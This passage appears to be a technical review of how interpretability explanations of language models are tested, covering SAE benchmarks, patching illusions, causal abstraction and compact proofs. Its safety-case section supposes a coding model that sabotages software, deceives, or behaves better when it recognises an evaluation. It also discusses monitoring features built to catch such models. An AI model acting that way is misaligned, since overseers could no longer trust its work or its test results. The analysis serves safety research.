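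In another comparison, they started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for every band of word frequency, then added those found for only one band. Accuracy rose by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random connections contributed only 1 to 3%. This comparison is more informative because the random connections had a working core to attach to. A stricter control would run the whole search on a network with random weights, or with shuffled answers, and measure the score it reaches when there is no mechanism to find.

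### Benchmarks that rank a perfect dictionary too low

A score can also be wrong for a good explanation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, whose 16,384 true features are known. As one of his controls, he added an oracle autoencoder that could not be improved, whose directions and coefficients are exactly those of the 4,096 most frequent true features.

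Two scores failed. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, for instance on texts in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most associated with gender. In its standard setting, which ablates ten features, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several related classes, ablates the features that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others. The table shows how the scores correlate with true quality, measured as the average similarity between learned and true directions:

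| Score | Fewest features used | Middle setting | Most features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one true feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| The same, for features too rare for the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing uses 1, 4 or 16 features, and the other scores ablate 10, 100 or 500. The third row is a negative control. It uses only features beyond the 4,096 that the autoencoders had room for, so the score should not track autoencoder quality, yet it does so better than on features the dictionary could contain. For spurious correlation removal, better autoencoders score worse once the test ablates many features.

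Chanin found the same problem on Gemma-2-2B, where he ran the tests repeatedly during training. With 500 features ablated, both scores declined as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal declined even in its standard setting for two of four autoencoders. He advises against using either score. Spurious correlation removal was also the test on which Karvonen's improved autoencoders got worse, as described in the section on loss recovered, so that drop may not mean much.

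The other scores are noisier than researchers tend to assume. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each have to differ by about 3.9 × *s* before one can be confident that the autoencoders themselves differ. This threshold is 0.035 for probing with one feature, slightly more than the headline gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline and full training. It is 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 features, where the average score is only 0.094.

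The most reliable score was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, with a threshold of 0.004 to 0.008. Even this score separated variants of one design poorly. Probing also becomes uninformative when scores are high. On the artificial data, when the classifier could use 16 features, almost every autoencoder identified single true features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing scores against known features because both need real text.

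Even with unlimited data, probing would still measure only what a feature's activity correlates with, not what the feature does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. They also tested predictions of whether removing a single feature would make the answer more or less likely, across four model-autoencoder pairs. Predictions based on how activity and answers vary together got the direction right in only 17 to 35% of cases, partly, it seems, because the fitted formula used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. Predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91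 to 97% of cases.

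## Testing whether the parts are the model's own

A decomposition can pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests and still describe a computation the model does not normally perform. Both tests measure the output of an altered model, and the alteration can activate a pathway to the output that is inactive when the model runs normally. Stricter tests limit what an experimenter may insert into a part and specify in advance the output that should result.

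### A direction that works without being used

Researchers often look for a concept in a single direction of an activation. To test a direction *v* of length 1, they run the model on one input and give its activation *h* the value along *v* that the activation *h′* has on another input. Everything perpendicular to *v* stays as it was:

patched activation = *h* + ((*h′* − *h*) · *v*) *v*

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even though the model does not use *v*. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × *h₁* + 2 × *h₂* + 1 × *h₃*. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output, because the first unit tracks *x* but has an outgoing weight of zero, and the second could change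 the output but is always 0.

Suppose *x* is 1 and the patch comes from a run where *x* is 5, so *h* = (1, 0, 1) and *h′* = (5, 0, 5):

| Patched direction | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the first unit supplies the difference between the two runs and the second unit passes it on. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output. Someone who judged the combined direction by its effect on the output would conclude that it stores *x* as well as the third unit does.

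In a transformer's MLP, some combinations of neurons will correlate with a concept but have no effect on anything later in the model. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in the Mary and John task that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. One group of heads writes this signal and the Name Mover Heads read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and the original study of the circuit had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that produces the desired output when patched. Their score is the share of the logit difference between the two names that the patch removes.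 At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the experimenter patches | In the MLP | In the main activation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part of it that they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |

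(For the main activation, "later components" means the three Name Mover Heads, since no direction there is invisible to everything that follows.)

The direction in the MLP behaves like the combined direction in the small network. Removing the part that nothing reads eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right name. The direction in the main activation keeps its effect when the part that nothing reads is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the Name Mover Heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the signal. In a control of the kind described in the previous section, they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in its hidden layer, with an even stronger effect.

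Fact editing has the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect vanished when they patched the whole MLP or removed the unread part of the directions. ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a rank-one change to an MLP's weights, is close to an intervention along a single such direction. This would explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

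### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the inputs determine the directions along which an activation varies, and that these directions need not be perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore. Even a good direction will therefore usually have a part that later layers ignore, and removing that part will weaken the patch. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the correct answer. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The third unit therefore also looks like an illusion under the test that exposed the MLP direction.

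The 1.8 comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length. Stretching it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, makes the output 5 again. But the test still can't distinguish the two directions, because the output of a network with a single output number depends on only one direction. The part of the misleading direction that affects the output is that same direction, so it also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer lets the two directions exchange roles. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the main activation, which are separate components.

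Wu and colleagues also doubt the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The score can also be high when a patch has little effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have learned to always return one answer. The directions for the Mary and John task, by contrast, had to work on new names and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about the score. They argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would reverse the model's choice.

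None of this affects the comparison with the whole MLP, because that comparison does not depend on how one divides the direction. The two groups also agree on where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, a patch in the main activation after layer 8 produced the predicted name in 70% of cases, while a patch in the MLP did so in 4%.

### When a part does more than the whole

Patching one part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest of the activation has an opposite effect on the output. In the MLP above, the direction's effect is 46.7% and the whole activation's is −8%, so the effect of the rest must be roughly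 −55%.

Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the MLP contains two opposed signals that normally cancel and that the direction has isolated one of them. If this explained the result, the same pair of signals would have to exist in almost every MLP between two communicating components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the patch matches the effect of a real change of input. On film reviews, a direction learned in the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement. Inside the network, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than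 patching the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation next to any learned effect, which takes little compute and no training. This reference is less exact inside the network, where later layers can still read the original input from other token positions. A learned effect larger than the reference also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The direction in the main activation that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. But benchmarks have treated larger effects as better evidence. On CausalGym, for example, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. By this analysis, the higher score doesn't show that DAS has found the concept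 more precisely.

### Predicting the result of a swap

The patches above are simple interchange interventions, in which the experimenter swaps in a part's value from another input and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The prediction can be much more demanding if it comes from an explicit algorithm. In causal abstraction, the general framework for this, a researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. The algorithm describes the network to the extent that their outputs agree. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

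In a standard test task, a network receives two pairs of items and must determine whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the two results.

| Input | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
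| First input with the left variable from the second | No | No | Yes |

Both inputs have the answer "no", but the swap should produce "yes". A part that carried only the second input's final answer would fail the test. The test is therefore harder to pass by accident than ablation, where the expected result is often only a worse score.

A map can still be designed to pass this test. Since a variable rarely corresponds to a few whole neurons, researchers learn a map that translates the activation into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. DAS allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under assumptions they consider reasonable.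 The main assumption is that every input produces a distinct activation at every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. It can identify both inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give this answer.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map might be impossible to learn from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible nonlinear maps and scored them on new examples. They used Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm that solves the Mary and John task by checking the order of the names. The maps reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when the models had random weights. The algorithm also matched the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task at all.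 With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's ability over the course of its training, and came close to perfect only at the end.

Allowing only linear maps is an obvious response, and it has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. But if a model stores something nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it, and a researcher who then switches to a more flexible map has no principled limit on how flexible to make it. The restriction is also insufficient protection, because the misleading directions in GPT-2 small were linear, and one of them worked with random weights in the MLP.

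Guo and colleagues prove that a model's activations and outputs on natural inputs do not determine how it responds to an edit in a direction along which those activations never vary. In the copying network, natural activations always have the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so no input can produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1). The network's response to that activation shows something about the network, but not how it handles its inputs.

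### Exchanging values that should mean the same

Interchange interventions test the variables in an explanation. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests what the explanation leaves out. Gao and colleagues summarize its two requirements in their work on weight-sparse transformers. If two values of a node have the same meaning under the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any other value it takes on ordinary training text must not affect performance either.

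One neuron in their quotation-mark circuit is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. If the explanation includes only the sign, a value of 0.8 from one program and a value of 2.1 from another should be interchangeable. If the model does worse after the values are swapped, their size carries information that the explanation leaves out.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. To see whether a node's exact value matters, they replaced every node in a circuit with a switch between two constants. Many circuits could still do their tasks, but the results were noisy and some nodes clearly needed more than two values. One node takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, and the values of others grow steadily through a text. The poor scores with values from other code, mentioned earlier, show that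 the circuits also fail to meet the second requirement.

Mean ablation can miss a dependence between nodes. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit always have opposite values, *n* and −*n*, and the model adds both to its output. Their averages also cancel, so mean ablation changes nothing and both nodes look irrelevant. If the experimenter instead takes the two values from different texts and draws 3 for one node and 1 for the other, the output is off by 4. The model depends on the two values being opposite, and the circuit leaves out this dependence.

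Chan and colleagues objected that mean ablation can push a model into unnatural states, affect its score unpredictably and remove variation the model depends on. Gao and colleagues answer the first two points with the argument mentioned earlier, that such disturbances mostly hurt a circuit's score. They answer the third by reporting that performance collapsed when they ablated the circuits. This is weaker reassurance, because it shows that the model needs the circuit but not that it can do without everything else. The pair of cancelling nodes would also pass this check. Gao and colleagues expect that full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing.

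### Tracing a replacement model

Attribution graphs for large models usually describe a substitute for the original model. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose features each read the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Substituting it for the original MLPs gives a replacement model, in which researchers can follow how one feature influences another. Šekrst and Geld compare studying this replacement to biologists' use of model organisms. The graph holds for the original model only if the two models work alike. Matching outputs can't establish this, because two programs can return the same sorted lists using different methods.

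In the main example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features in the original model and inserted features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

As Šekrst and Geld point out, the features belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from the original model, so the check is partly independent of the transcoder. If the graph had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared. The specific answer also suggests that later layers treated the inserted vector as a state and retrieved its capital. An edit that only made the model more likely to talk about California would be expected to produce "California", and general damage would produce nothing sensible.

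The inserted vector might instead promote "Sacramento" directly. Making the same edit on a question about the state's largest city would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the earlier one predicts "Los Angeles".

The swap also does not show how much the model normally relies on this step. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and a direct association between Dallas and Austin adds 2. After the swap, "Sacramento" has 3 and "Austin" has 2, so the model answers "Sacramento" even though the direct route is intact. Measuring the direct route would require suppressing the Texas features without inserting anything. As the subspace experiments showed, an inserted vector may also act through a path that the model does not use on real questions. A natural baseline would be the effect of copying the whole activation from a question about a Californian city.

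Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the kinds of evidence that a feature has a role in the model's mechanism. They would count a result like this as moderate evidence because it comes from a targeted edit that had the predicted effect. They reserve the highest grade for work that also controls for reconstruction error and tests alternative pathways. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs do not fully explain where attention heads attend, and that the general connections between features are noisy enough that researchers have to trace each prompt separately.

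Gao and colleagues tried another kind of substitute, a weight-sparse model trained alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. During training they also ran hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and penalised any change in the output. This trains the two models to agree at intermediate layers as well as at the end. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second edit, concerning the colon after "while True", had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

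### Ablating pieces of the weights

A replacement model can pass such checks and still divide the computation in a way that is impossible in the original model. Suppose a layer only multiplies a two-number vector by 5, and its inputs point in a hundred different directions. A transcoder could learn one feature for each direction and imitate the layer perfectly. Ablating one feature would stop the response to one direction and leave the other 99 intact. No change to the layer's own weights can do this, because a linear layer that treats two different directions correctly treats all of them correctly. The hundred features therefore describe the inputs rather than the layer's single operation.

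Mechanistic faithfulness requires every ablation of a part to correspond to a change in the model's real weights, which rules out features of this kind. According to Goodfire, the company behind much of the work on parameter decomposition, no method based on activations has yet fully met this standard.

Parameter decomposition guarantees the correspondence because its components are pieces of the weight matrices, and ablating one means subtracting it. But any arbitrary split of the weights also has this property, so the method needs further requirements. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* requires that each component be as simple as possible and that as few as possible be needed on any given input. During training, small auxiliary networks estimate each component's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each component by a random number between its importance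 and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and penalises any change in the output. A component with an importance of 0 can therefore be scaled anywhere from absent to fully present, while one with an importance of 1 stays unchanged. A separate penalty keeps the importances low.

Using random strengths reveals components that cancel each other out. Suppose the method splits a weight of 3 into pieces of 3, 7 and −7 and treats the last two as unimportant. The total is 3 when both are fully present or both are absent, but at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 it becomes 3 + 6.3 − 1.4 = 7.9, and the output is wrong. Training therefore has to merge the two pieces, shrink them or count them as important.

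Random strengths are less effective against many small errors. Suppose there are a hundred supposedly unneeded components, half adding 0.1 to the output and half subtracting 0.1. With random strengths, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.3. If all the positive components are kept and all the negative ones removed, the total is off by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging combination of strengths during training, and call the result adversarial parameter decomposition. The search can change only the strengths of components with low importance.

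Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters. With every component fully present and only the leftover piece removed, the model performed as well as one trained with about 82% of the original compute. This is little evidence that the components are the right ones, since only the leftover was missing. The attack is the harder test. The decomposition held up moderately well against about 20 steps of search for a damaging combination, but not at all against 160 or more. They doubt that complete robustness would even be desirable. It would also be hard to achieve, because thousands of components are unneeded at any one position and a long enough search can line up small effects that would otherwise offset each other. But if complete robustness isn't the standard, there is no clear point at which a decomposition is robust enough.

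The searches changed which parts looked important. When Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs from the components, adversarial ablation was important for identifying the ones that contributed to the output. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found with milder forms of ablation. Their method also splits up attention layers, which has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders.

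Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the stochastic method to transformers and tested it on a case where the right answer is known, a toy model that continues repeated sequences. Such a model needs two steps. One attention head records the previous token at each position, and a second uses this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered both steps. They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, where no complete answer exists for comparison.

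*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the 67-million-parameter model, tried a more practical check by fine-tuning selected components. Results improved when its author narrowed the selection to the one component whose description mentioned only German. The author reasonably regards targeted, predictable editing as some evidence that the components reflect real structure. But ROME also edits facts successfully in layers that do not seem to store them, so a successful edit to a set of weights doesn't show that the model already used those weights for that purpose.

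## Which tests a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It starts with a main claim, for example that a coding model used inside one company is very unlikely to sabotage the software it works on. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims. A high score on an interpretability test can become part of a safety case only once someone shows which claim it supports.

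In one of its risk reports, Anthropic sets out such an argument in numbered claims. One concerns what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training. Another is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and a third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. The report lists exploratory interpretability work under this last claim, alongside exercises using deliberately flawed models and tests of whether the model recognises an evaluation.

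### Presence, absence, and monitoring or removal

Suppose a developer finds that its coding model sometimes inserts a security hole, and traces this behaviour to a dozen features. The developer might then make a presence claim, which is that these features mediate the behaviour when the model inserts a hole. This claim concerns cases the developer already has, and most of the tests described so far suit it well.

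Absence is the claim that nothing else in the model produces security holes. A single counterexample would refute it, but the developer cannot prove it with any number of successful tests, because it covers every input the model will receive and every part of the model the developer has not named.

The developer might also claim that monitoring the features, or deleting them, is enough to prevent harm. Monitoring can rely on a feature that doesn't help cause the hazardous behaviour, as long as the feature is active whenever the behaviour occurs. Deletion works only if the features cause the behaviour, and it must also leave the model usable for other work.

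| Claim | Tests that bear on it | Tests that don't settle it | A false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Keeping and removing the features; swaps with a predicted result; the same tests on controls | Reconstruction error; average loss recovered | An inserted direction works through a path the model doesn't normally use |
| Absence | Removing many subsets; searching again after removal; tests of the residual; worst-case bounds | One sufficiency score, however high; one successful removal | Only a rare input activates the second route |
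| Monitoring is enough | Detection rate on new and reworded examples of the hazard; false alarms in ordinary use | Ablation; reconstruction error | The feature responds to words that happen to be common in the test examples |
| Removal is enough | Behaviour after deletion on new inputs, under attack and after further training; side effects | Sufficiency of the features; detection rate | Another route takes over later |

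Detection rates for rare hazards are hard to establish because there are few examples. If an alarm catches all 30 known cases, its miss rate could still be about 10%, since an alarm that misses one case in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. The cases also have to resemble those in deployment, which is doubtful if the developer wrote them.

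### Why one successful removal is not enough

Even if the hazard disappears when the developer ablates the features, another route to it may exist. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy model that shows why. The model has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each 0 or 1, and six parts. It returns 1 if the sum of the parts' outputs is odd and 0 if it is even. Part 1 computes *x₂*. Parts 2 and 3 both compute *x₁*, and parts 4 and 5 both compute whether the inputs differ, so each pair cancels. Part 6 is always 0. The model therefore outputs *x₂*.

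| Parts left running | Output |
|---|---|
| All six | *x₂* |
| All except part 1 | Always 0 |
| Parts 2 and 4 only | *x₂* |

Parts 2 and 4 can compute *x₂* together without part 1, but parts 3 and 5 cancel this second route. Removing only part 1 therefore destroys the behaviour and makes part 1 look like the only route. Removing parts 3 and 5 as well restores the behaviour. Further training that weakened parts 3 and 5 could have the same effect as removing them.

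Hadad and colleagues also use the model to show that a circuit can be larger than it needs to be even when every part looks necessary. Parts 1, 2 and 3 form a working circuit that fails if any one of them is removed, but it still works if parts 2 and 3 are removed together.

A more ordinary reason a removal test can miss a route is that different inputs can use different routes. Suppose 98% of the prompts that trigger the hazard use the known route and 2% use another. There is a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance that 50 test prompts all use the known route, which would make the removal look completely successful. A backup that takes over immediately, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, is easier to notice because the behaviour survives the ablation.

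Developers can reduce this risk by searching for a circuit again after the removal, attacking the altered model with new prompts, and training it a little further to see whether the behaviour returns. Each of these checks could reveal a second route, but none can prove that no such route exists.

### The argument for absence

A developer who wants to show absence usually has to rely on the whole decomposition. Reviewers read through the labels of all the features, find none that would produce the hazard, and conclude that the model will not produce it. This argument has four premises:

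1. The decomposition reproduces the model's behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. The tested inputs represent deployment.
3. The labels are true.
4. The residual contains nothing hazardous.

If all four hold, a hazardous behaviour in deployment would have to run through the features, and their labels should reveal it. This also assumes that the hazard has its own label. Features for reading a password, opening a connection and sending text can be harmless individually but dangerous in combination.

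Loss recovered, KL divergence and a circuit's faithfulness score support the premise that the decomposition reproduces behaviour. But they are averages, so they barely change when a reconstruction fails on one token in a million.

Average sufficiency is weakest as evidence when the hazard is rare. Rare hazards are also the most likely to remain at release, because ordinary testing should reveal most of the common ones. Worst-case results help more, such as a circuit's performance on its worst prompts or the results of a deliberate search for damaging ablations.

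Evidence that the tested inputs represent deployment has to come from comparing the tests with real use, because no intervention on the network can establish it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point to a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The tests also fail to represent deployment if they omit the hazard's trigger, or if the model recognises them and behaves better during them.

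Interpretability scores give the labels some support, since they measure how well a description predicts where a feature is active. Šekrst and Geld recall that when OpenAI researchers first automated this kind of labelling, for neurons in GPT-2, they acknowledged that a high score doesn't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. The second kind of label may fail on new data. Swaps with a predicted result test a label more directly, but researchers usually do them for only a handful of features, while an absence argument requires testing every feature.

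The most relevant test for the residual is to run the model on an average activation plus the residual and check whether the behaviour is gone. The share of an effect that passes through error nodes is also relevant, and so is causal scrubbing's requirement that anything irrelevant can be replaced with values from other inputs. All three show only that the residual is harmless on the inputs tested, so the premise about the residual depends on the premise about deployment.

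The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of the four premises and treats the doubts as independent should be only about 66% confident that all four are true.

### Reasoning features or reasoning words

Several studies report finding features for reasoning by comparing a model's activations on text with step-by-step reasoning to its activations on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning itself or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

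Ma and colleagues first give a reason to expect the second. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text contains a fixed signal for "wait" with a coefficient of 1, and a part that varies with the wording and the steps, spread over 100 perpendicular directions with coefficients of 0.1. Both parts have the same total squared size. With the standard sparsity penalty and λ = 0.4, the best code shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 = 0.2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. The coefficient for "wait" becomes 0.8, and the other 100 become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this, but only for an idealised dictionary, and they present it as motivation for their experiments.

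The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Google's Gemma 3 models. For each feature, the researchers compared its peak activation on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts using

*d* = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

and kept the 100 features with the largest *d*. They then looked up the words and phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features by a *d* of at least 0.2. That counts small effects, and the researchers took the best of several ways of inserting words, which favours finding one. But in the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of every 100 features showed a large effect, a *d* of at least 0.8.

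For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It guessed what a feature detects and wrote texts that should activate the feature but contain no reasoning. It also reworded the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most, keeping their meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the original maximum. A reworded text counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

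None of the 248 features examined in this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrasing such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

As a small extra check, the researchers amplified each of the three highest-ranked features in one model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They consider this kind of intervention, called steering, poor evidence of whether a feature encodes reasoning, and these results fit that view. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the intervention that produced 13.6% probably damaged the model's answers in general.

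This test is strict, since a feature involved in reasoning might also respond to "wait". It would help to know how often a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as one for dogs, holds up under the same search. Ma and colleagues also leave open that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may mix reasoning with its usual wording. They do show that a large difference in a feature's response to two sets of texts is not enough to justify labeling it a reasoning feature.

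In a safety case, false negatives on reworded texts are more worrying than false positives, which waste reviewers' time. If a feature labelled "deception" does not activate when the model deceives in different words, reviewers will wrongly conclude that no deception took place.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tests so far cover a limited number of inputs and ablations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its inputs.

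"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. The explanation is simple. The model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

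A proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues call the method pessimal ablation, because the proof assumes that every part the explanation leaves out takes the value that hurts the model most. If the explained part puts the right answer 3 logits ahead and the rest could reduce that lead by at most 2, the model's answer is certainly right. If the rest could reduce it by 4, the proof counts the input as an error, even if the model gets it right.

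| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, with looser sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof saves work because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right when the smaller numbers are all the same, it is also right on mixtures of them, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proofs are even shorter, but they treat more of the model as either matching the explanation exactly or behaving as badly as possible.

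The refinement in the last two rows shows how much this pessimism weakens the proof. Suppose one part of a model adds *y* to the right answer's lead and another subtracts *y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can't rule out the lead shrinking by 10. Combining the terms that depend on *y* before taking the worst case removes the error, but this requires knowing how the parts relate.

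Compact proofs also measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade any causal explanation, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof. It draws on the result that faithful explanations give tighter bounds. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, models whose attention came closer to the simple rule got better bounds from proofs of the same length.

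Later work used such proofs to compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two permutations of five objects, for which earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms. Neither explanation yielded a useful lower bound on accuracy. A proof based on a new explanation that unified them guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time brute force takes. The bound was lower for the other 55%, so either the explanation was incomplete or the bound was too loose.

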